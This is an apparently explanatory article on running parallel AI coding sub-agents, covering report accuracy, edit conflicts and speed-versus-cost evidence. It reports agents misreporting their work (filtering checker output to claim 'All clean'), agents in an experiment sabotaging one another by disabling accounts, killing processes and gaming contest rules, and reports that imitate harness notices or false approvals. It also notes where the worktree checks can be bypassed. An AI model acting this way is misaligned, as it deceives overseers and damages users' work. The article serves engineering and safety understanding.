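As Anthropic described it in November 2026, Claude Code scans every sub-agent's final report before the coordinating agent reads it. If the report imitates the harness's own notices or the start of a user's turn, the scan inserts a backslash so that the imitation reads as ordinary text. It also adds a warning line at the top if the report imitates one of those notices or mentions settings that switch off permission checks. The scan never removes or rewords anything.

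The harness also adds a header to each report returned as a sub-agent's result, stating that any instructions or approvals in the report are the sub-agent's words and carry no authority from the user. A background sub-agent's report arrives in a notification that the harness labels as an automated event, so the coordinating agent has less reason to mistake it for a message from the developer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the scan doesn't judge whether text is malicious and doesn't replace restrictions on what a sub-agent can reach. The scan looks for particular patterns, so it would let a plain sentence such as "the payment handlers need the same change" pass without a warning but would flag an honest report about a project's permission settings. The header is also only text, so it makes the coordinating agent less likely to act on a false approval but can't rule this out. Anthropic found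 that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

If the coordinating agent follows an instruction from a report, its tool calls still go through the session's permission checks and sandbox. In one permission mode, a classifier also reviews the sub-agent's work and report before the coordinating agent receives the report. These controls help only if they cover the forbidden action. If the harness has no rule protecting the payments directory and the session accepts file edits automatically, the edit goes through.

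### How errors add up over ten reports

Even fairly reliable reports become unreliable in numbers. Suppose a coordinating agent combines ten reports, each of which is right with probability 0.95, and their errors are independent:

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

So in about four cases out of ten, at least one report is wrong. Now suppose a check catches and repairs 80% of the errors and never damages a correct report. Each report is then right with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.99, and:

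0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

The 0.95 is an assumption and may be too high. In Yang and colleagues' sample, annotators found no unfaithful claims in 63% of reports. At that rate, all ten would be free of such claims only about 1% of the time. The 63% may be too low for sub-agents, though, because one unfaithful claim was enough to count against a report, and a work report to a developer probably makes more claims than a sub-agent's answer to one narrow question.

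The sub-agents' reports may not be independent either, because the sub-agents often run on the same model and may make the same mistakes. Smyth and colleagues report that in their proof-review job, agents that approved a faulty proof often restated the wrong step in its correct textbook form, as if they had recognised a familiar argument instead of reading the one in the file. Ten copies of the same model could all make this substitution.

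Shared errors can make it more likely that all ten reports are right. If the reports were always right or wrong together, that chance would be 0.95 rather than 0.60, but their agreement would provide no extra evidence. Shared errors can also weaken the check, because a checker built on the same model may miss the errors that the sub-agents make. If it catches only 40% of them, each report is right with probability 0.97 and all ten with probability 0.74. There is little direct evidence on this point. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a forum post about Anthropic's safety testing, raises a similar concern that agreement between evaluators from one model family may reflect shared assumptions.

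### Making reports easier to check

A coordinating agent can ask for a report in fixed fields instead of a free summary. For the handler sub-agent, a useful report might look like this:

- Done: 18 of 19 handlers call check_limit(), with the file and line of each call.
- Evidence: the test command, its exit code and the number of tests passed, failed and skipped, all from a run after the last edit.
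- Inferred but not tested: clients receive the correct response when they exceed the cap.
- Not done: one handler, because its endpoint accepts requests without an API key.
- Changed files: the full list from Git.

The "not done" field makes leaving something out a deliberate choice, but it doesn't guarantee honesty. Smyth and colleagues' prompts already asked agents to explain how they had scoped their reviews, and most incomplete reviews were still misleading. A field is more useful when something other than the sub-agent can verify it. For example, the harness's record of tool calls shows which files the sub-agent opened, and the researchers used such records to catch the false claims. In a workflow, where a script handles the results, the developer can also make the script stop if a required field is empty.

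Evidence in a report needs to match the claim it supports. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent filtered a code checker's output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." and reported "All clean". A later run found a formatting error, because that line can appear even when the checker has found problems. An exit code, the number a program returns to indicate success or failure, would have been better evidence. Yang and colleagues recommend that reports state, for each claim, the version of the code it concerns, the conditions of the test and what nobody has checked yet. They haven't tested whether this changes what readers of the reports decide.

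They also warn against rewarding an agent only for avoiding false claims, because it can do that by saying very little. If 18 handlers work and one doesn't, the report "the handlers may need further work" contains no false claim but is nearly useless to the coordinating agent.

A separate agent can compare the report with the transcript, which keeps the transcript out of the coordinating agent's context. Yang and colleagues built such a detector on GPT-6 Astra and guided it with their list of typical false claims. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its flags were correct. When they asked the same model to find any unfaithful claims, it found 60%, and 79% of its flags were correct. The vaguer request missed many unfaithful claims, though the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list.

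The coordinating agent can verify the most important claims itself by rerunning the checks that settle them. A Git command that lists every changed file shows whether anyone edited the payments directory, and its output is usually only a few lines long. To check the limiter, the agent can send a test copy of the service more requests than the cap allows and see whether it refuses the extra ones. In Claude Code, the developer can also attach a script that runs a check whenever a sub-agent finishes, even if the coordinating agent forgets to.

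Such checks take seconds or minutes, while a false report that gets through can take longer to sort out. In the SWE-chat cases, dealing with a misleading claim after a user challenged it took a median of three further user messages and about six minutes of recorded agent time. In one in ten cases, it took more than 32 minutes.

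## When parallel sub-agents edit the same code

The combined code in the rate-limiting job can fail even if every sub-agent does its part well and reports it accurately. Parallel edits come together only afterwards, in a shared directory or when somebody merges them.

### Three kinds of conflict

Sub-agents can overwrite each other's work when they edit in the same directory. Claude Code allows this by default because a sub-agent starts in the main conversation's working directory, as Anthropic explained in November 2026. Suppose the limiter and test sub-agents both read the service's settings file. The limiter sub-agent adds the cap and saves the file. The test sub-agent then saves a version based on the copy it read earlier, which removes the cap. Git gives no warning because neither sub-agent has committed anything. Sharing a directory also makes test results harder to interpret, because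 the test suite runs against other sub-agents' half-finished edits. A sub-agent may then try to fix failures that would soon have gone away.

When sub-agents change the same lines in separate copies of the code, merging the copies causes a conflict. Git stops the merge, marks the lines and leaves a person or an agent to resolve them. Merge conflicts are therefore easy to notice, but whoever resolves one can still lose one side's change.

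In a semantic conflict, each change works alone and Git merges them cleanly, but the combined program is wrong. Suppose the coordinating agent starts the limiter and handler sub-agents at the same time, before deciding what identifies a client. It tells both only that check_limit() takes one piece of text. The limiter sub-agent expects a user name so it can count requests by user, but the handler sub-agent passes the IP address, the network address that a request comes from.

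Both values are text, so the program runs, and the edits are in different files, so Git merges them. The limiter's tests pass because they use user names. The handlers' tests pass because they replace the limiter with a stand-in and check only that each handler calls it. In the running service, however, the limiter treats each address as a separate user. As with the endpoint that had no API key, everyone in an office shares one allowance, and someone who switches from the office network to mobile data gets a second one. To find the fault, a test would have to send requests from two users at the same address through a real handler to the real limiter.

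### How often edits overlap

Suppose a repository has 200 files and two sub-agents each edit five, chosen at random. The probability that they have no file in common is:

195/200 × 194/199 × 193/198 × 192/197 × 191/196 ≈ 0.88

So two sub-agents overlap in at least one file with probability 0.12. Ten sub-agents form 45 pairs, which gives 45 × 0.12 = 5.4 expected overlaps. The chance that no pair overlaps is about 0.2%.

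Git can usually merge edits to different parts of one file, so an overlap doesn't always cause a conflict. The calculation also leaves out semantic conflicts, which can occur even when the agents edit different files.

Real edits overlap more than random ones because the parts of one job usually concern the same feature, and some files change with almost any feature, such as the settings or the table that maps addresses to handlers. If all ten sub-agents choose their five files from the same 20, each pair overlaps with probability 0.81, and the expected number of overlapping pairs rises from 5.4 to about 36.

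Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a Git branch named "mvp-game-loop". Two sub-agents that each need a helper function may likewise put it in the same file under the same name.

### File ownership

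A coordinating agent can prevent most overlaps by giving each sub-agent files that no other sub-agent may edit. In the rate-limiting job, one sub-agent would edit the limiter, another the 19 permitted handler files, and another the tests.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (Lu, Tjoa and Cirac, 2026) describes a project to translate a theorem from theoretical physics into Lean, a language whose compiler checks every step of a proof. A coordinating agent gave each sub-agent one set of files to edit and another to read. Sub-agents working in parallel had separate sets to edit, but the researchers call this "a working convention rather than an enforced restriction". The sub-agents had shell access, so they could still change files outside their sets.

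The convention was good enough for the team to finish a core proof of about 62,000 lines in 233 files. But Lean's compiler rejects a proof that another agent's edit has broken, and few web services have such a strict check.

Ownership works badly for files that several parts need. If the limiter sub-agent owns the settings file, the test sub-agent has to ask for changes to it or break the rule. Ownership also would not have prevented the mix-up between users and addresses, because the limiter and the handlers were already in different files.

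One of Anthropic's August experiments tested what agents do when nobody assigns the files. Swarms of 10 to 80 agents each had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for the web. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a forum and a code repository. The agents were mostly peers. One of the three prompts named a chief executive that assigned work to the others, and another prescribed roles, but neither made much difference.

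Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents. Agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 edited shared files but merged few of their changes, and the merged share fell steeply as the number of agents grew. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them open. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because the typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with substantial sharing.

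Two of the newer models settled on something like file ownership without anyone dividing up the files for them. This made merging easier, but all the swarms' games were still poor, with confusing interfaces, and ran at unplayable speeds.

### Locks

A lock reserves a file or task for one agent until that agent releases it. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an Anthropic project in which 16 copies of Opus 4.6 used locks while writing a compiler. There was no coordinating agent, and each agent worked on its own copy of the repository. InfoQ covered the project in February 2026 in *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost*.

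An agent claimed a task by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git's synchronisation forced the second to choose a different one. After finishing, an agent merged the others' changes into its copy, pushed the result to the shared repository and deleted the task's text file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini found that the agents could handle them.

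This worked well while there were many separate failing tests to choose from. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is one huge task. The locks kept agents from working on the same named task, but couldn't split the kernel build into separate tasks. The agents all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so having 16 of them didn't help.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established compiler. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. The selected files were fine if the kernel worked, and if it failed, the program could narrow the fault down by recompiling some of them with GCC. This let agents fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together although they worked separately, and finding them took further tests. These failures resemble a semantic conflict,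 but the fault was in the compiler, not in two agents' edits to the kernel.

The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000-line compiler can build Linux for three types of processor and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Towards the end, though, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out. There was no comparison run with fewer agents, so we can't tell how much the parallel work helped.

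Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had more trouble with locks. It started with agents of equal rank that coordinated among themselves. According to BestHub's *How Cursor Scales Autonomous Coding Agents to Hundreds*, a secondary account, 20 of these agents produced about as much as two or three. ZenML, another secondary source, attributes this to agents waiting for locks and avoiding risky work. Carlini's agents may have waited less because they had hundreds of independent tests to work on.

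### Worktrees

Worktrees keep parallel edits in separate directories. In Claude Code, the developer can ask for worktrees during a session or require one in a sub-agent's definition.

Claude Code enforces part of this separation, whereas the Lean project relied on agents to follow a convention. The enforcement protects the main checkout, the copy in which the developer normally works. Anthropic listed four checks in November 2026:

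- Claude Code blocks its file-editing tools from changing anything in the main checkout.
- It blocks a shell command that would run in the main checkout, or whose working directory it can't verify.
- It blocks a command that redirects Git to the main checkout.
- It refuses a command if it can't tell from the text whether any Git operation in it would stay inside the worktree.

None of the checks tracks which files a shell command writes, so a sub-agent could use `cp` to overwrite a file in the main checkout. Only the session's permission rules and sandbox might stop it. For PowerShell commands, Claude Code checks only the working directory.

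A worktree also doesn't enforce the developer's two prohibitions. A sub-agent could still edit the payment handlers in its worktree, and a later merge would bring those edits into the main code. It could also push directly from the worktree to the shared server.

A new worktree can also lack code that the sub-agent needs. By default, a Claude Code worktree starts from the repository's default branch on the server, usually `main`, and not from the parent's current commit. In the rate-limiting job nobody is allowed to push, so the server doesn't have the new limiter. A handler sub-agent in a new worktree wouldn't have `lib/limiter` to import, and might report the problem or write a second limiter.

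To avoid this, the developer can set `worktree.baseRef` to `"head"`, which starts new worktrees from the parent's latest local commit. The coordinating agent must still commit the limiter before starting the handler sub-agent, because the new worktree won't include uncommitted edits. According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, a developer using the Codex app picks the starting branch for each worktree and can include the current branch's unstaged changes.

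A new worktree also lacks files that Git doesn't track, such as a local file with passwords for the test database. Claude Code can copy these if the developer lists them in a `.worktreeinclude` file. But if all the worktrees use the same test database, parallel test runs can interfere with each other even though the code is separate.

When the work is done, somebody still has to merge the copies. With worktrees, agents' conflicting edits cause merge conflicts instead of overwriting each other, which is an improvement because Git reports merge conflicts. Worktrees don't prevent semantic conflicts, where changes merge cleanly but don't work together.

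### Interfaces fixed first

As with the mismatched bird and background, the best protection against a semantic conflict is to settle shared decisions first. The coordinating agent can write them down as an interface, which specifies how one part of a program calls another. For the limiter, it might read:

> check_limit(user_id) counts requests by signed-in user. Pass the account's identifier, never a network address. It returns false when the user has exceeded the cap, and the handler must then respond with status 429.

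Including this text in both task messages would make the two sub-agents much less likely to disagree about users and addresses. In a language with type checking, the coordinating agent can also define a UserId type that the limiter requires. A handler that passes an address as plain text then fails the type check when the sub-agents' code is combined, even if the sub-agent that wrote it ignored the instructions.

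The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a similar arrangement in a later Cursor experiment. Agents recorded decisions in shared design documents, and code that depended on a decision included a reference to the document, which the compiler checked. The references make it easy to find where a choice came from, but a valid reference doesn't guarantee that the code follows the decision.

Settling an interface early can also spread a mistake. In the Lean project, agents adopted an extra condition that made the theorem easier to prove but limited it to a much smaller class of cases. The proofs were correct, so the compiler accepted them, and many later results came to depend on the condition. After the human reviewers objected, the agents had to reorganise many earlier arguments. Lu and colleagues say such mistakes take the most work to correct. Something similar could happen in the rate-limiting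 job if the interface counts requests by user but some endpoints accept requests from people who aren't signed in. The count would fail on those endpoints, and 19 handlers might already depend on the interface.

An interface covers only the decisions that somebody thought to include. The interface above doesn't specify whether the handler should call the limiter before or after checking the user's password, so two sub-agents could still choose differently.

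### An integrator, or workers that merge for themselves

An integrator is one agent that combines the sub-agents' finished work. It can merge one branch at a time and run the full test suite after each, so that a new failure can be traced to the latest branch. If merging and testing take four minutes per branch, ten branches take 40 minutes, even if ten sub-agents wrote them all in five. An integrator also finds problems only after the work is finished. It would discover that the handlers pass addresses after the sub-agents had already written them, and it may miss the problem entirely if the tests don't cover that case.

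Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* gives Cursor's account of running hundreds of agents on one project, where they wrote over a million lines of code. Cursor tried an integrator but dropped it because it became a bottleneck. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, says that in the final design planners and sub-planners create tasks, workers carry them out, and a judge decides after each cycle whether the project is complete. The planners are coordinating agents, whereas the agents in Cursor's first attempt were peers. The workers resolve merge conflicts themselves, and according to ZenML, hundreds of them could push to one branch with few conflicts.

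Cursor used this design to build a web browser of over a million lines in a week. In a separate migration to React (a library for building web interfaces), agents added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000 over three weeks. Cursor reported these results itself, and line counts are weak evidence of quality. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that Cursor never meant the browser for outside use and expected flaws in its code.

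The Decoder reports that in the later experiment, planners that knew about one another also blocked each other with competing edits. Cursor then had a neutral agent resolve merge conflicts as they occurred. Most merges don't involve this agent, so it should cause less waiting than an integrator that handles every branch.

In the same experiment, Cursor let agents change code outside their assigned areas and relied on compiler errors to show what else needed changing. This may suit a research project with no users. In the rate-limiting job, it would let a sub-agent edit code in the payments directory, and the compiler would not flag those edits as out of scope.

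### Assignments that contradict each other

These remedies assume that the sub-agents' goals are compatible. Suppose one sub-agent must make refused requests return status 429, while another must keep every existing response unchanged. Each can undo the other's edits, treating them as bugs. Separate worktrees would only delay the conflict until the merge.

Anthropic tested an extreme version of this in August 2026. Each trial used three copies of one model, each in Claude Code on its own virtual machine. All three had to migrate the same Python backend, which was on a fourth machine, but each was given a different target language. The agents were peers and didn't know about each other at first. They had four hours per trial, and the researchers ran 120 trials per model.

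With every model, agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent first locked the others out and then restored their access.

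A truce didn't always serve the users either. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losing agents gave up on what their users had asked for. One agent looked for contest rules that seemed neutral but would favour its own language. Other agents stopped, explained the conflict and asked for a human, which seems the better response when none of the agents has the authority to choose.

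The experiment exaggerates the danger for ordinary delegation, because its agents had administrator access to the shared machine and no coordinating agent in common. A coordinating agent can compare its task messages before sending them and ask the developer about any contradiction. It can also tell sub-agents that others are working on the same code, so they don't mistake an unexpected edit for an attack. Neither step helps if the coordinating agent doesn't notice that the goals conflict.

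### One writer, many readers

The simplest way to avoid conflicting edits is to let only one agent edit while others search, test or advise. Yan (2026) recommends this in *Multi-Agents*, Cognition's April revision of its 2025 argument against splitting work among agents. Yan reports that a narrower class of multi-agent systems now works, where several agents contribute intelligence but "writes stay single-threaded". The earlier objection still applies to swarms of agents writing in parallel, which Yan finds have seen little meaningful adoption.

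Yan also discounts the C compiler and browser projects as guides to ordinary development, because they had simple success criteria that a machine could check. Carlini's experience supports this, since his agents succeeded with the kernel only once GCC could supply a known-good result. A developer can test whether the rate limiter enforces its cap, but choosing whether it counts by user or by address is a product decision.

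The essay is less strict about larger jobs. Cognition's Devin can act as a manager that divides a task, such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, and starts child Devins to do the pieces. The children presumably write code in parallel, which seems to conflict with having a single writer. Yan argues that the manager keeps their decisions from fragmenting, and that networks of agents negotiating freely are "mostly a distraction". The essay gives no figures on how well the manager does this, but it lists problems Cognition ran into. Managers gave overly detailed orders about code they didn't know well and assumed that the children could see what they saw. The children didn't pass on discoveries that affected the others unless Cognition did extra work to make them.

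Searching is much easier to share than editing, because an agent that misses something doesn't damage another agent's work. In another of Anthropic's August experiments, 45 peer agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents told to look only in certain directories found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws found by the forum group were outside those directories, and within them the two methods found flaws at a similar rate per token. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the two searches mostly complemented each other.

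Even when only one agent edits the code, its decisions can conflict, especially after the harness has summarised the earlier ones. If a read-only sub-agent surveys the handlers while that agent is changing them, its report may describe code that no longer exists.

In the rate-limiting job, the rule would prevent only one piece of parallel work, writing the tests alongside the handlers. The survey only reads, so it can still run in parallel with the limiter sub-agent. The coordinating agent can then resume that sub-agent for the handlers and the tests.

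## What parallel sub-agents gain and what they cost

Having one agent do all the writing means giving up some parallel work. The time lost depends mostly on how much of the job has to run in sequence.

### The limit on speed

Suppose a share s of a job must run in sequence, and n sub-agents split the rest evenly. Compared with one agent, they can be at most this many times as fast:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

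Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. If 40% of the job must run in sequence, ten sub-agents give:

1 / (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 / 0.46 ≈ 2.2

If 40% of a coding job can't be split among sub-agents, running them in parallel can make the job at most 2.5 times faster, however many there are. A job that takes one agent 100 minutes would take ten sub-agents at least 46, with 40 minutes for the part that can't be split and 6 for the rest. Coordination reduces the speedup further. Another 15 minutes for task messages, reports and merging would bring the total to 61 minutes, a speedup of about 1.6.

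*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much agent work could run in parallel. A language model labeled which earlier steps each step of a benchmark run depended on. In sessions with less than 25,000 tokens of context, an average of 1.3 model calls could have run at the same time. In sessions with more than 100,000 tokens, the average was 2.7. If every call took equally long, 2.7 would also be the highest possible speedup, about what the formula gives for a job in which 37% of the work must run in sequence.

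The formula also assumes that the sub-agents get equal shares. A job takes at least as long as its critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in order. Suppose the survey in the rate-limiting job takes 4 minutes, the limiter 6, the handlers 12 and the tests 8, so one agent needs 30 minutes. The handlers can't be started until the limiter is done, so the job takes 18 minutes even with a sub-agent for every part. If one agent does all the writing and only the survey runs in parallel, the job takes 26 minutes. Adding a second agent to write the tests saves 8 minutes, minus the time for the extra handoff.

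Running more sub-agents at once doesn't necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for coordinating agents, compares the time a model's delegated work would take in sequence with the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but its gain was no larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest gain while running a moderate number of sub-agents.

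Redundant sub-agents also inflate this kind of ratio, as *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) points out. If two sub-agents run the same ten-minute search in parallel, the ratio is 2, although one agent would have finished just as quickly. To learn what sub-agents add, we need to compare them with an actual run by a single agent.

### Sub-agents against a single agent on whole programs

Lyu, Yin and Zhang (*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, 2026) made that comparison with the sub-agents built into Codex. The agents had to build whole programs, and hidden tests scored the results. In NL2Repo, one of the two benchmarks, the agent gets only a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it also gets a working copy of the program it has to rebuild. It can run this reference program on any input and compare the output with its own.

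The researchers drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ten at each of three levels of difficulty. They compared an agent working alone with one allowed, by an added sentence, to delegate parts of the task when useful, with up to 20 sub-agents at once. The agent delegated in every run where it could, typically starting seven to ten sub-agents. All agents in a run shared a directory. A run ended when the agent declared the task complete, or after four hours. The score is the share of hidden tests passed, and the researchers also scored a saved copy of the work every five minutes.

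With GPT-5.6 Sol in every role, the averages were:

| | NL2Repo, one agent | NL2Repo, with sub-agents | ProgramBench, one agent | ProgramBench, with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score | 67.7% | 70.6% | 76.2% | 77.4% |
| Cost at list prices | $3.02 | $11.56 | $5.69 | $18.32 |
| Duration | 26.6 min | 19.3 min | 39.3 min | 40.2 min |
| Score after 20 minutes | 64.6% | 70.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% |
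| Score after spending $3 | 67.1% | 31.5% | 67.6% | 0% |

On NL2Repo, sub-agents added 2.9 points to the single agent's score and saved about a quarter of the time, at 3.8 times the cost. On ProgramBench, they added 1.2 points at 3.2 times the cost and saved no time. Each extra point cost about $3 on NL2Repo and $10.50 on ProgramBench. For a fixed budget, the single agent was the better choice on both benchmarks, because the coordinator and its sub-agents had to spend about four times the single agent's average cost to match its score.

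The difference in speed comes partly from what the tests check. NL2Repo's tests check each module separately, so modules that sub-agents write in parallel start passing early. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent 16.9%. ProgramBench's tests run the whole program, which can't work until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. A coordinating agent typically wrote that file after 11.6 minutes, and an agent working alone after 9.0.

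Lyu and colleagues also tried cheaper sub-agents, pairing a GPT-5.6 Sol coordinating agent with sub-agents on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose input tokens cost a twentieth as much. These teams still cost more than the single agent and scored lower on both benchmarks, with 65.3% on NL2Repo and 74.0% on ProgramBench. The coordinating agent's own work still added to the cost, and that agent had to deal with weaker work from the sub-agents.

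Chance could explain the 1.2-point gain on ProgramBench. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, and repeating the comparison reversed which setup scored higher on 10 of the 30 tasks. With 30 tasks and two runs per setup, variation of that size would typically shift the difference between the two averages by about one point if the runs vary independently, which is nearly as much as the gain itself. However, the team also outscored the single agent with two later models, by 71.0% to 69.5% with GPT-6 Sol and by 84.2% to 79.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol. More than half of the GPT-6.1 Sol gain comes from one task, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%.

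### Why sub-agents help on hard tasks

Lyu and colleagues studied ProgramBench's hard tasks, where sub-agents gained more, and propose three reasons for the gain: sub-agents check the program more, start with an empty conversation, and write code in separate modules.

The evidence on checking comes from 16 hard tasks. The researchers read 17 single-agent runs by hand, and in every one GPT-5.6 Sol stopped right after one of its own checks passed, although many hidden tests still failed. While rebuilding a database tool, for example, it never tested a connection to a database. The researchers then told the single agent to try out the reference program's whole public interface before writing any code and to compare its work against the results before finishing. On atlas, another database tool, this instruction raised the single agent's score from 47% to 75%, and sub-agents raised it to 77%.

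Across the 16 tasks, the instruction added 6.7 points on average and raised the cost by 50%, while sub-agents added 8.8 points and raised it by 275%. The average overstates the instruction's typical gain because much of it comes from a few tasks, such as atlas. The median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for sub-agents. With GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, the instruction made little difference on average.

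The average gain from sub-agents on these tasks also shrank with each model generation, from 8.8 points to 6.0 and then 2.8. Lyu and colleagues connect this with how long the newer model works as a single agent. GPT-6.1 Sol worked for 67 minutes on average before it stopped, about twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, which left less for sub-agents to add. That explanation is plausible, but the trend is shaky. Atlas alone accounts for almost two of the six points by which the average fell. The median gain rose before it fell, from 4.9 points to 6.7 and then 3.1. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, all of which are among the 16, the median gain rose with each generation, from 2.0 points to 5.6 and then 8.4.

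To test whether clearing the conversation helps, the researchers kept agents working on three hard tasks past the point where they would have stopped. After 8 to 12 hours, when a single agent was improving only slowly, they copied its code into two new runs. One resumed the old conversation, while the other cleared the conversation every three hours and kept only the code and notes in the workspace. The cleared sessions were ahead over the first hour on all three tasks, with both the oldest and the newest model.

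By the end, however, they were clearly ahead in only one of the six comparisons, GPT-6.1 Sol on delta, a tool that displays differences between files. The resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. Fresh sessions tried other features and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour. A new team started from the same code improved sooner than the cleared single agent, but did no better for the same money.

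The evidence for modular code also comes mainly from delta. When GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone, it put all 7,728 lines in one file, while its team wrote 22 files. The team finished 16.2 points ahead but spent $1,201, compared with $260 for the single agent. The team was also clearly ahead at equal cost, and clearing the single agent's conversation didn't close the gap. Perhaps the smaller files made the program easier to extend. In a control run, a single agent received the team's instruction to divide the work into modules and test each one. The instruction accounted for at most a quarter of the team's lead after four hours. So either sub-agents contribute something else, or the instruction alone doesn't make an agent write modular code.

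Dividing the code also caused failures of its own. On solar, a compiler for the Solidity programming language, the team with GPT-5.6 Sol ended 20.4 points behind the single agent. Its coordinating agent had added a rule that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line contains such a string, so the compiler began rejecting valid programs. The coordinating agent ran 27 checks afterwards, but all of them used one-line programs. The rule broke 138 tests that had passed before, though most of the gap came from another 296 tests that the team never passed.

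Both single agents and teams broke code that the rest of the program depended on, but teams did so more often and more severely. Two of 30 extended team runs ended with a program that would not build, compared with none of 38 single-agent runs. In an extra task, to build an interpreter for the Lua language, the coordinating agent wrote the core and assigned each of nine standard libraries to a sub-agent. The finished program failed 76 tests that the single agent's program passed. Of those tests, 69 required two libraries to access the core's record of running functions, but no agent had built that connection.

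### Claude Code and the limits of the study

The results look similar on Claude Code, though Lyu and colleagues ran each setup only once per task there. On ten random ProgramBench tasks, sub-agents raised Opus 5.5's average from 90.7% to 95.5% at 3.1 times the cost. Nearly all of the gain came from three tasks, which improved by 12.6 to 18.6 points. On six others, the coordinating agent started at most two sub-agents, and the scores with and without sub-agents were within two points of each other. On ten NL2Repo tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 94.4% alone and 90.5% with sub-agents, mostly because the teams left out helper code on one task.

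Opus 5.5 also stopped too early when it worked alone. On atlas it stopped after an hour at 81.7%. It reached 91.1% when the researchers kept it working for four hours, and 91.5% when they told it to try out the reference program first. But on solar, its team beat its single agent by ten points at about 1.6 times the cost, so GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result there doesn't mean the task is unsuited to delegation.

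Most developers can't use the simpler fix, because few projects come with a finished program to compare against. On four hard NL2Repo tasks that also lack one, GPT-5.6 Sol was told to check every example in the specification instead. It scored lower on all four than it did without that instruction. Sub-agents raised the score on three of the four by 6 to 10 points.

The tasks also differ from ordinary work: every agent built a program from scratch, whereas the rate-limiting job changes an existing service. Lyu and colleagues left out benchmarks of small repairs because a repair usually changes a few lines in one place, leaving little to run in parallel.

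### What kind of task divides well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did include small repairs. It compared single agents with several kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models of the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation or earlier. The team and the single agent had the same total budget, so each member of a team could do less. In one kind of team, a coordinating agent directed the others and combined their results. In another, agents worked independently and the software simply joined their answers.

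| Benchmark | Work | Change with a coordinating agent | Change with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | +0.2% | −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | −1.2% | −11% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to existing code | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting in Minecraft | −50.3% | −70.0% |

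These are relative changes. In absolute terms, the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved fell from 52.2% to 50.6%. Eight models attempted 20 tasks each, so the drop is two or three attempts out of 160 and could easily be chance. Still, the team showed no sign of a gain on the benchmark most like ordinary maintenance.

Finance-Agent and PlanCraft show why it matters whether work can be split. In Finance-Agent, one agent can read regulatory filings for a merger while another follows the news and a third looks at the effect on operations. In PlanCraft, crafting an item means looking up a recipe, placing the materials and finishing the item, in that order. The agent teams assigned the recipe and the inventory to separate agents, although looking up either takes only a moment, and they used up their budget on messages.

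Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This broadly agrees with the larger gains that Lyu and colleagues saw on hard programs. The 45% figure is too uncertain to use as a cutoff, though, because it comes from a statistical model that explains only 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it. It also doesn't transfer to Lyu and colleagues' study, where scores are the share of tests passed within each task, not the share of tasks solved.

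Their figures for error amplification need even more care. Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, and agents under a coordinating agent 4.4 times. These numbers estimate, from the tokens in the run logs, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many answers were wrong. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. On SWE-bench Verified, independent agents failed 55.6% of the tasks and single agents 47.8%, a ratio of 1.16. The amplification figure also didn't help to predict performance once the model included other measures of coordination. Having one agent check results before combining them makes sense, but the amplification figures don't measure how many failures that prevents.

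### Why search gains more than coding

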